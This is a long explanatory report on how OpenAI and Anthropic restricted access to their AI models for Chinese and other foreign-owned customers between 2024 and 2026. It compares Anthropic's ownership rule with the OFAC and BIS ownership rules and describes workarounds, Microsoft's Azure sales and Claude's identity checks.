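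The email didn't mention China or any other country. Reporters worked out the likely targets from OpenAI's list and from complaints by people who had received the email. Heise online could confirm that users in China had received it, but not whether users in Russia, Iran or Cuba had.

People in supported countries received it too. unwire.hk (2024) collected complaints from users in Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Ukrainian user, a developer, had used the API only from a server in the United States and his own machine in Dnipro. When he wrote to OpenAI, he got an automated reply apologizing that his region was not supported, although it was.

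Some of these warnings may have been mistakes, but others probably weren't, as one developer found out after pressing OpenAI's support staff for an explanation. In *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, the developer reports that about 5% of their company's API traffic had come from China, Hong Kong and Macau before 2 June. The company ran its app on Cloudflare Workers, which runs code in many data centres around the world, usually in one close to the user. When someone in Hong Kong opened the app, the request to OpenAI could therefore come from a machine in or near Hong Kong, even though the developer was somewhere else.

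The developer had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which was causing the trouble. OpenAI didn't seem to provide that information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. The developer also suspected that support staff were deliberately avoiding any mention of China. The fix was to have the app block users outside OpenAI's supported countries. Developers who had never thought about the Chinese market now had to screen customers by location.

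### An old rule with new enforcement

GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that OpenAI blocked API access from China on 9 July. The rule behind the block was old, although many headlines gave the impression of a new ban. OpenAI's terms had restricted customers to supported places since at least March 2023, and China had never been on the list. Consistent with this, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company was taking "additional steps" to block traffic from regions it did not support, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools*. The article also notes that the company's guidelines already warned of blocked or suspended accounts.

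A Chinese start-up could hardly have argued that OpenAI had given up the rule by not enforcing it for a year and a half, because companies usually guard against that argument in their contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, provide that failing to enforce a term does not waive the right to enforce it later.

OpenAI has not explained what the additional measures were, and it is hard to tell how well they worked. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported two weeks before the deadline that developers with servers abroad had noticed no immediate effect. After the deadline, Asia Times reported that people in mainland China and Hong Kong could no longer connect to ChatGPT through VPNs. That claim seems too sweeping, because a provider can recognise the addresses of well-known VPN services but can't easily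 tell whether a private server in Singapore has a Singaporean or a Chinese customer.

### Why OpenAI acted in 2024

US law did not require OpenAI to cut off China, though that was one of several explanations outsiders proposed after the company gave no specific reason. GZERO Media found no action by the US or Chinese government that forced the decision. The Batch reported that the Commerce Department was planning to restrict China's access to the most advanced American models, but the export controls then in force were aimed at chips. Microsoft, which is subject to the same US law, openly kept selling OpenAI's models to Chinese customers. Even in July 2026, when the US government restricted some individual frontier models, it had no general ban on Chinese-owned companies using American AI software, according to The News International.

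The law did matter for other countries affected by the cutoff. Iran, Cuba, Syria and North Korea were all under US embargo in June 2024, and the OFAC settlements with BitGo and BitPay had shown that it looks bad for a company to have evidence of users' locations and not act on it. OpenAI's email began with the words "Our data shows", so the company had such evidence for some of its traffic. A company in that position might decide to enforce its whole country list at once instead of separating the embargoed countries from the rest. That would make China's cutoff a by-product of sanctions compliance, but this is a guess that nobody at OpenAI has confirmed.

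Several reports connected the emails with a rule that the US Treasury had proposed a few days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. Yicai Global mentions the proposal alongside a guess by Securities Times that OpenAI was thinking of legal compliance and data security. The rule was still a draft in June 2024, and it covered investments such as buying shares in a Chinese start-up. It would not have stopped OpenAI from selling that start-up access to a model.

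Timing is therefore the only evidence for the connection, and it is not especially strong. OpenAI's support staff told the developer with the Cloudflare app about traffic from before 2 June, about three weeks before the Treasury's proposal. OpenAI may have looked up those figures later, but the date suggests that it was already examining where its traffic came from before the proposal.

There is better evidence that OpenAI was worried about misuse. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft identified five state-linked hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used AI services for tasks such as debugging code and writing phishing messages. OpenAI later reported covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The Decoder presents the API restrictions as part of OpenAI's response to this misuse.

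The misuse was real, but the cutoff was a poor remedy for it. OpenAI could close the accounts it identified, as the two companies had already done in February. A state hacking group can rent a foreign server to get around the block at least as easily as a start-up can. Israel, one of the countries in the propaganda report, is on OpenAI's supported list and was not affected. OpenAI also found that the campaigns had reached few people. The misuse may well have made OpenAI more willing to enforce its list, but the company did not publicly give it as the reason.

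Broader security concerns are also a plausible motive. PYMNTS places the cutoff amid pressure from Washington on technology companies to keep AI products from China, and cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had begun to screen staff and job applicants more strictly. This shows that OpenAI was taking the risk from China seriously at the time, though screening employees is different from restricting API access. The fear that Chinese companies would train their own models on OpenAI's answers, known as distillation, became prominent later, and OpenAI publicly accused Chinese competitors of it in January 2025. There is little evidence that this concern influenced the June 2024 decision.

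Commercial caution is probably the main reason for the cutoff, although the evidence is circumstantial. GZERO Media called the decision "likely prophylactic", meaning that OpenAI was acting ahead of rules that the government might impose. The company would have looked bad in Washington if a congressional committee had found it knowingly serving Chinese developers against its own policy. Leaving may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because it would still make some money from Chinese customers who moved to Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI's departure*, OpenAI received 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models.

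### Free tokens for OpenAI's customers

Chinese AI companies began competing for these customers within a day of the emails. About ten companies offered to help them switch, according to Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. They mostly gave away tokens, the word fragments that AI companies count to bill for the text a model reads and writes.

| Provider | Free tokens | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
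| Baidu | 50 million for its Ernie model | Extra tokens to match the customer's OpenAI credits; unlimited use of some older models |
| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million for Qwen-plus | A much lower price than OpenAI's |
| Zhipu AI | 50 million for GLM-4 and 100 million for the cheaper GLM-4 Air | Training courses; membership benefits and technical support for heavy users |

The token figures come from The Batch, and the other terms from The Batch, Chen and Caixin Global. The offers were less generous than they sound. If an app uses 1,000 tokens per question, 50 million tokens cover 50,000 questions. That allowance might last a small start-up for weeks, but a popular app could use it up in a day. Baidu's promise to match OpenAI credits was probably worth more to a large customer, because it grew with the amount the customer had already bought.

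Free tokens also don't spare developers the work of switching models. They have to rewrite the instructions their apps send to the model, test the answers again, and accept that some features may get worse. Heise online suggested that companies had been using OpenAI through proxies because Chinese models were not yet as good. The gap was closing, however. Alibaba's Qwen2 had just come first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, averaging 43.02 out of 100 to Meta's Llama 3's 36.67. The ranking did not include OpenAI's models, so it shows only that developers in China had a respectable alternative.

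Nobody seems to have published a count of how many customers moved. OpenAI didn't disclose how many organisations it had warned, and the size of the Chinese companies' offers doesn't show how many people accepted them. Before the cutoff, one market insider predicted that companies which failed to find a replacement quickly would go out of business, Yicai Global reported. Securities Times, in a version carried by Futu News, also warned beforehand of a "catastrophic disaster" for start-ups that had merely put their own interface on OpenAI's models. Customers could also keep using a server abroad or buy the same models from Microsoft.

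### Microsoft kept selling

Microsoft, which has a licence to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, kept offering them in China. The day after the news of the cutoff, Microsoft's Chinese branch invited developers on the messaging app WeChat to move to Azure, Tom's Hardware reported. Three Azure customers in China confirmed that they still had access, and Microsoft also served Hong Kong.

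A Microsoft spokesperson said in July 2024 that nothing had changed and that the company still provided access to "eligible customers" in China, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*. The models ran in data centres outside the country. A Chinese bank could therefore sign a contract with Microsoft and send its questions to a machine in, say, Singapore, much as the start-up with the rented server had done, but with its supplier's knowledge and approval.

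Individual developers could also use this route at first, but on 21 October 2024 Microsoft closed the service to individuals in mainland China while keeping it open to businesses, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Microsoft's notice cited regulatory requirements. Feng specifies in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that these were local requirements, so the change seems to have resulted from Chinese regulation rather than a decision by OpenAI or the US government. Individual developers had now lost both lawful routes to the models within four months.

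Large companies made heavy use of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure. According to the fullest account, The Straits Times' *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, Azure's AI revenue in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after growing by 400% the year before. It was growing faster there than in any of Microsoft's other sales territories. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant customers, and all four companies train their own AI models.

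Much of the companies' spending supported their expansion abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources. It is unclear what most of them used the models for, so these sales do not mean that many people in China were chatting with OpenAI's models. Microsoft ran automated checks to stop customers from building competing products, but it did not watch Chinese customers more closely than others. OpenAI had complained privately that Microsoft was not doing enough to prevent distillation.

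The disagreement resurfaced in November 2026, when ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly another $500 million on Azure, mainly for OpenAI's models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. Microsoft executives told OpenAI that they had found no evidence of distillation by ByteDance, which they believed used the models mainly for tasks such as writing software, according to IT之家's *字节跳动被曝与微软洽谈 5 亿美元 Azure 合同，惹 OpenAI 强烈不满*, a Chinese summary of the report. This is some reassurance, but Microsoft is the seller, and its ordinary monitoring might not catch a careful customer.

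CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on China, asked Microsoft for a briefing on 18 November and said that it should not sell AI tools to ByteDance. Microsoft replied that it complied with the law and honoured its agreements with partners. Moolenaar objected to the sale as bad policy but did not say it was illegal, so he presumably considered it legal.

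OpenAI probably can't close this route on its own. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in April 2026, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft negocia US$ 500 milhões em IA com dona do TikTok* (2026). The licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can sell through other cloud companies, but Microsoft still sets its own policy on selling the models in China. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft do prohibit running the models in data centres inside China, where somebody might steal them.

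### OpenAI's policy in late 2026

OpenAI's rule is still based mainly on location. The company warns that "accessing or offering access" to its services from an unsupported country may lead to a blocked or suspended account. "Offering access" covers developers whose apps serve people in China, even if the developers are in Berlin. OpenAI's May 2025 business contract also forbids customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts.

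OpenAI's terms for individual users also prohibit using the services in an embargoed country or for its benefit, or on behalf of anyone with whom trade law prohibits dealings. China is not under embargo, so OpenAI has to rely on its list to exclude ordinary Chinese users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November, contain no rule about a customer's location or owners.

A week later, on 20 November, new usage policies took effect. They require prior authorisation for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models, such as model routers, which pass each request to one of several companies' models. Apps that only use a model to power a feature are exempt, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). The policies also explicitly ban using the models or their answers to train competing systems, or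 commissioning others to do so. None of the changes that Infobae describes depends on where a customer's owners are. The authorisation rule could still hinder the proxy businesses that OpenAI set out to block in 2024, since a router can serve people whom OpenAI would refuse.

OpenAI has not published a rule that restricts customers based on who owns them. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplies the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and that all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

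OpenAI may still consider ownership when deciding whom to serve. It told the Financial Times that it allowed "certain companies" with Chinese owners to use its tools in countries where it could apply safeguards and monitor misuse, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. This wording implies that it turns others away, and The Information reported in November that OpenAI kept most Chinese firms from using its AI. OpenAI has also cut off customers for what it suspects they did. In June 2026, it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it had detected possible distillation.

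This approach lets OpenAI keep Chinese-owned customers it trusts, but outsiders can't predict its decisions from the published terms. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore, for example, can't tell from them whether OpenAI will accept it, or what evidence might change the decision.

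## Anthropic's rule against companies controlled from unsupported countries

Anthropic would give the Singapore games studio a clearer answer than OpenAI does. If a company headquartered in China owns most of the studio, Anthropic won't serve it, even if all its employees live in Singapore. Anthropic adopted this ownership test in September 2025, though no US law required one so broad.

### The announcement of September 2025

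Anthropic had previously restricted access by location, so a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary in a supported country. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that Chinese companies were doing this and extended its restrictions to any company or organisation whose ownership structure makes it subject to "control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted", wherever it operates. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

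A parent owns a subsidiary directly if it holds the shares itself, and indirectly if it holds them through another company. In its announcement, Anthropic described majority ownership as one form of control, so it may also refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake. It did not explain how it would decide whether such a company was controlled from China.

Anthropic's rule covers companies controlled from any place missing from its list of supported countries. Ethiopia was missing in April 2026, so the rule excluded London companies with an Ethiopian parent. News reports tended to describe the rule more narrowly, as a measure against a few hostile states. For example, The Decoder titled its article *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

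Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services. It feared that subsidiaries abroad would use Claude to build applications that ended up serving a hostile army or spy agency. It also feared that they might use Claude to improve their own models, for instance by distillation, and compete with technology companies from the United States and its allies. This last concern is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

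The rule also fitted the public position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that he had called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an advanced model that stunned Silicon Valley.

An Anthropic executive estimated the rule's cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue, according to an AFP report that TRT World carried. Anthropic had put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion that August. If the executive meant a yearly loss of $200 million to $300 million, the company was giving up roughly 4% to 6% of its sales, a real sacrifice but one that such a fast-growing company could afford. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in the same report, called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major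 US AI company, but expected its commercial effect to be modest. The Decoder noted that some of the lost business was likely to go to Anthropic's rivals. Those customers would then still have had a strong American model.

### Two government rules about owners

The US government had used ownership tests for years before Anthropic did. OFAC's **50 Percent Rule**, in its present form since August 2014, covers any company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Americans must freeze that company's property and stop dealing with it, even if the company itself is not on any list. The rule depends on ownership alone. If a blocked businessman owns 40% of a company and runs it day to day, the company is not automatically blocked, though OFAC advises caution because it may sanction such a company later.

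BIS introduced a similar test, the **Affiliates Rule**, on 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that exporters may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Before the rule, a listed company's restrictions did not automatically apply to its legally separate subsidiaries. Some listed companies had taken advantage of this by trading through affiliates, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

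The Affiliates Rule extends those restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned by one or more listed entities, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). It also applies to owners on BIS's separate Military End-User List and to some people and companies that OFAC has blocked. *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, explains that the change brought export controls into line with OFAC's rule.

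The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. The United States had agreed to the suspension in exchange for China pausing its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had extended their truce by two months. Exporters could not tell whether the extension covered the Affiliates Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS settled the question on 5 November, four days before the suspension was due to end, with a notice that keeps the rule suspended through 10 January 2027, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls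 for Affiliates* (2026). As of December 2026, the rule has not been repealed but has no effect, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

Crowell & Moring advise exporters that they still have a duty to investigate signs of a listed owner. That is debatable, because the suspension covers the part of the regulations containing BIS's guidance on such warning signs. A careful exporter would probably investigate anyway.

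| | OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | BIS Affiliates Rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who count | People and companies that OFAC has blocked | Companies on two BIS lists, and some people and companies that OFAC has blocked | Any company headquartered in an unsupported region; under the 2026 policy, people there too |
| Threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more | More than 50%, as one case of control |
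| Adds several owners together | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Control without a majority | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself | Enough |
| Consequence | Americans must freeze its property and stop dealing with it | Exporters need a licence for covered items | It loses access to Claude |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Suspended through 10 January 2027 | In force |

The most important difference is that both government rules start from lists of named owners, while Anthropic's rule goes by the owner's country. BIS put the Chinese developer Zhipu AI on the Entity List in January 2025, so the Affiliates Rule, when in force, covers a subsidiary in which Zhipu holds a majority. Anthropic refuses that subsidiary too, but it also refuses the subsidiary of a Shanghai restaurant chain that is on no list, which the Affiliates Rule doesn't cover.

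Reviving the Affiliates Rule would not make Anthropic's rule redundant. The Affiliates Rule does not use the Pentagon's 1260H list, which includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. It also governs exports of items under BIS's jurisdiction, and it is far from obvious that answering questions on a server in the United States counts as such an export.

The government thresholds are slightly stricter than Anthropic's. If a Chinese company and a French one each own half of a joint venture, OFAC or BIS restrictions extend to the venture if the Chinese company is on the relevant list. A half share doesn't meet Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50%", but Anthropic could still exclude the venture if the Chinese partner controlled it in some other way, such as by appointing its chief executive.

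### Working through the shares

Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, which owns 60% of an Irish one. The Shanghai company's economic share of the Irish firm is 36% (60% of 60%), so €36 of every €100 the Irish firm pays in dividends belongs to it. But it holds a majority of the Singapore firm, which holds a majority of the Irish one.

The government rules apply only if the Shanghai company is on OFAC's or BIS's list, so we assume it is. OFAC then works down the chain one company at a time. The Singapore firm counts as blocked because a blocked company owns at least half of it, and the Irish firm does because the Singapore firm owns at least half of it. OFAC does not use the 36% figure. BIS's rule gives the same result, since it also counts ownership by "unlisted entities that are subject to license requirements" because of their own owners.

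Anthropic's announcement gives no method for measuring indirect ownership. If Anthropic multiplies the stakes, the Irish firm is 36% Chinese-owned and below the threshold. If it assesses each link separately, as OFAC does, the firm is above the threshold. The method hardly matters here, because the Shanghai company can choose the Singapore firm's directors, who can choose the Irish firm's, and on any ordinary reading that is control from an unsupported region. Such control is possible even with a much smaller economic share. With 51% stakes at each of three links, the company at the top controls the one at the bottom with a share of about 13%.

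The two methods can also give different results in the other direction. Suppose the Shanghai company owns 40% of the Irish firm directly and 40% of the Singapore firm, which owns another 40% of the Irish firm. The Shanghai company's economic share of the Irish firm is 40% plus 40% of 40%, or 56%. If the Shanghai company were blocked, OFAC's method would not block the Irish firm, because the Singapore firm's stake doesn't count when a blocked company owns only 40% of the Singapore firm. Anthropic would exclude the Irish firm if it multiplied and added the stakes. If it worked link by link, it would need other evidence of control.

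Now suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of the Irish firm and its Irish founder owns the other 40%. If OFAC has blocked both companies, it adds their stakes to get 60%, and the firm is blocked even though they are unrelated. If OFAC has blocked only one, the total is 30% and the firm is not blocked.

BIS also adds the two investors' stakes together even if they are on different lists. It then applies the stricter of the two investors' restrictions, according to National Law Review. If BIS normally refused licences for one investor and reviewed them case by case for the other, it would normally refuse them for the Irish firm.

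Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the rule covers this firm. The announcement refers to ownership by "companies", in the plural, and two companies headquartered in China own 60% of the firm. Both are subject to the same government, so the worry about compulsion applies to each. But neither can outvote the other shareholders on its own, and the founder is the largest of the three shareholders. If the test is control, the founder has a decent case that the firm should be allowed. Read literally, the rule probably excludes the firm, but Anthropic could have removed the doubt by adding "in the aggregate", as BIS did.

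The doubt grows if one investor is in Shanghai and the other in Moscow. Together they still hold 60% from unsupported regions, but no single government could give orders to both. Start-ups are especially likely to face such questions because they often raise money from several funds in different countries, and those funds have their own investors.

### The policy in force since 12 November 2026

Anthropic now keeps these rules in its Supported Regions Policy, which business customers accept as part of their contract. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced the new policies that took effect on 12 November. The regional policy restricts access by location, place of registration or headquarters, and ownership or control, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

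Anthropic refuses service to people who are physically in an unsupported region, even if they work for an organisation that it serves elsewhere, according to *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين*, an article in which the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar repeats a report by Russia's RT. So an engineer from a Munich company can't use the company's Claude account on a business trip to Shanghai.

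An organisation registered or headquartered in an unsupported region can't use Claude, even if its staff work somewhere else. A Moscow software company can't get access by moving its programmers to Berlin. The same rule excludes the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker, even though the parent company can get an account in Germany.

The control provision covers organisations that people or companies from unsupported regions majority-own, directly or indirectly, or control in another way. The 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as majority owners. The newer wording also covers, for example, a Singapore firm that an individual in Shanghai personally owns.

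The rule is less clear when the owner has emigrated. Suppose a founder from Moscow now lives in Lisbon and owns all of a Portuguese start-up. EconoTimes describes the rule as applying to owners who are in unsupported regions, so the start-up could have an account under that description. However, the Russian technology site CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все. Claude перекрывает доступ к ИИ для компаний* (2026) refers to companies that "Russian persons" control.

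Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. A Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude, according to the Russian site The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said their accounts were closed after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport.

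Anthropic's exclusions in Ukraine go further than US sanctions. Al-Manar lists Crimea, Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, but the US embargo covers only Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. Anthropic may have wanted one rule for all the regions Russia claims.

The policy applies to the Claude website and app, the programming tool Claude Code, the work assistant Cowork and the API. It also applies to customers who get Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller, as the Russian daily Kommersant reports in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds, so without this provision a company that Anthropic had refused could buy the same model from one of them.

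Anthropic described the regional changes as a clarification, which seems fair. According to Al-Manar, the Russian site Rozetked found the same provisions in the previous version of the policy, dated 12 May 2026. The ban on control from unsupported regions dates from September 2025, and The Decoder reported then that it covered cloud customers. The wording had become more specific since the original announcement, for instance about individual owners, but Russian companies didn't lose any rights on 12 November.

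Anthropic also spelled out the rules because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to remove customers who were breaking its regional policy, according to Kommersant. CNews adds that the aim was to exclude those customers from the company's revenue. This makes sense, because investors would want to know if some of Anthropic's sales came from customers its own policy required it to cut off.

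### Ant Group and ByteDance

In July 2026, ten months after the announcement, staff at large Chinese companies were still using Claude, according to press reports. These companies included ByteDance and Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. They allegedly got access through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure, VPNs and other workarounds, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules, wherever they were.

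Overseas subsidiaries were the gap Anthropic had set out to close. Ant and ByteDance are also among the easiest owners to recognise, since a quick search links most of their subsidiaries to them. If Anthropic missed accounts in those subsidiaries' own names, it probably did not find many belonging to obscure Chinese-owned firms. But an ownership check on businesses would not have caught the accounts if employees opened them in their own names.

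Cloud sales make ownership harder for Anthropic to check, because the customer signs up with the cloud company, which holds the billing and company records. On Azure, Microsoft had to block Ant and ByteDance from using Claude while lawfully selling them OpenAI's models. Microsoft had little commercial reason to look hard for violations.

Anthropic's contract with its direct customers helps only a little in finding out who owns them. The *Commercial Terms* oblige customers to help verify their identity, but that clause refers to the Usage Policy, which governs what people do with Claude, and doesn't expressly mention shareholders. A customer that wanted to hide its owners could argue that it doesn't have to list them, though Anthropic could respond by suspending the account.

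The government rules put more pressure on the seller than Anthropic's rule does. If an exporter knows that a buyer may have a listed owner, BIS expects it to find out what percentage that owner holds, and the exporter may need a licence if it can't, according to National Law Review. OFAC can penalise a seller even if it didn't know that a buyer had a blocked owner. A cloud company that sells Claude to a ByteDance subsidiary doesn't risk a government penalty under either rule unless a sanctioned or listed party is involved. Otherwise, the worst it faces is probably a dispute with Anthropic.

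### Whether Beijing can compel a subsidiary abroad

Anthropic's argument for the rule depends on a chain of command. The Chinese government can give an order to a parent company in Shanghai, which can pass it to a subsidiary in Singapore because it appoints the directors and can replace managers who refuse. Neither the managers' opinions nor the subsidiary's address therefore offers much protection. Majorities at each link matter more than the 36% economic share because the parent needs most of the votes to pass down an order, but doesn't need most of the profits.

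The announcement doesn't name a law, but the usual example is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Chinese officials dispute the Western reading of the law. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not. But a company that did receive such an order would have no independent court to challenge it in.

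It is less clear what Beijing would gain from a subsidiary's Claude account. The subsidiary doesn't have a copy of the model, but it could run questions for a military laboratory or write software with Claude's help that the army later used. An intelligence service could do the same by setting up a front company with a respectable owner on paper and opening its own account. A large corporate account would mainly offer scale and cover, because a few thousand unusual requests are hard to notice among millions of ordinary ones.

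The fear that companies will have to share data is a weaker reason to refuse them service than the concern about what they, or the governments behind them, could do with Claude's abilities. A Chinese-owned hospital-software firm in Singapore may be forced to hand over patients' records, but it holds those records whether or not it uses Claude, so refusing it service doesn't protect the patients.

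Anthropic's announcement cites no case in which China forced a foreign subsidiary to give up access to an AI model. That isn't surprising, since such an order would be secret. But it means the argument depends on what the Chinese state could do, and readers have to judge how likely the state is to do it.

Government compulsion also can't be the whole argument, because democracies compel companies too. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A German company could cite this as a reason to avoid American AI. Anthropic's position makes sense only if it matters which government gives the orders. Anthropic openly takes that view, saying it wants powerful AI to advance "democratic interests".

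### Ownership and state control

Critics can reasonably object that ownership is a poor guide to state control. ByteDance, for example, has said that global investors own about 60% of it and that its founders and employees own the rest. It would not count as Chinese-owned based on shares alone. Anthropic excludes ByteDance because it is headquartered in Beijing, and excludes its subsidiaries because ByteDance owns them.

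A very small stake can also give a government influence. In 2021, a Chinese state-linked fund acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. The government may not need a stake at all. A Singapore company whose shareholders are all Singaporean passes Anthropic's test, but Chinese officials can still put pressure on it if it earns most of its revenue in China or its founder's family lives there.

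The test also excludes companies that are unlikely to interest any intelligence service. For example, three restaurants in Melbourne owned by a family in Chengdu can't use Claude, even to write menus. Anthropic also applies the test to owners from every unsupported region, including places such as Mali that it has made no argument about. Anthropic justifies the rule by citing authoritarian governments that threaten the United States and its allies, but it did not draw up its list of unsupported regions on that basis alone.

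Anthropic's best reply is that it can look up a company's shareholders but can't observe state influence. The US government uses the 50% threshold for much the same reason. The rule can be worth having even if it misses some companies, because anyone who wants to disguise a Chinese company has to find a real outside owner to take a majority, which is expensive and means giving up power over the business.

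That reply works better for the 50% threshold than for the general ban on control. OFAC looks only at ownership, so it misses some companies controlled by blocked people, but a bank with a shareholder register can usually tell whether the rule applies. Anthropic's rule also covers control, so it can reach a founder who has 30% of the shares and most of the votes, but it leaves customers less certain whether it applies to them. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing worked examples, as OFAC has done for its own rule.

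Judging companies one by one, as OpenAI appears to do, would be more accurate. The Melbourne restaurants would presumably pass such a review. But individual review takes staff and good monitoring, and outsiders can't check whether the AI company applies the same standard to everyone.

### A private company's foreign policy

Another objection is that Anthropic should not decide which countries' companies may use an important technology. Its announcement reads much like a government document because it refers to adversarial nations and to US and allied strategic interests. But voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers, and the excluded companies had no say in the rule. An exporter can apply to BIS for a licence to supply a listed company's subsidiary, whereas Anthropic's announcement offered no comparable way to request an exception.

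Anthropic can answer that companies routinely choose their customers. US law didn't oblige it to sell to ByteDance, and ByteDance could buy from OpenAI's partner Microsoft or use its own models. A refusal by one supplier among several is much less coercive than a government ban. This defence would be weaker if all the leading developers adopted the same rule, or if Claude became so much better than its rivals that companies couldn't compete without it.

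The government's own procedure also involves less consultation than the objection suggests. BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect before considering public comments, and still hadn't considered them when it extended the suspension in November 2026. The export-control statute exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult first, as Kelley Drye explains, but Congress gave BIS that power and can take it away.

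In the trade talks, the US government could offer to suspend the Affiliates Rule because it was the government's own rule, and it got a concession on rare earths in return. But it could not offer to suspend Anthropic's rule, which stayed in force throughout the truce. If the Chinese government came to see private bans as part of American policy, US negotiators would have to answer for restrictions that they had not imposed and could not easily lift. There is little sign that this has happened, perhaps because Chinese companies can still buy other American models.

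## Identity checks and account closures in 2026

To enforce its rules on location and ownership, Anthropic needs to know who and where its customers are. Besides checking network addresses and payment cards, it began asking some users for government-issued ID in April 2026. By November, holders of Russian and Chinese passports were reporting that Anthropic had closed their accounts after the ID check. One of them lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available.

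### How the checks work

A user who gets a verification prompt has to photograph an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, a company hired by Anthropic, compares the selfie with the document photo and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. Anthropic said at first that it would use these checks in a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. A revised privacy policy formalised them for free and paid consumer accounts from 8 July, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

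According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, the checks help the company prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, temporary papers or digital licences on a phone. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal. Someone verifying for an organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic could use these to find the organisation in a public register, but the page doesn't list shareholders' names among the required details.

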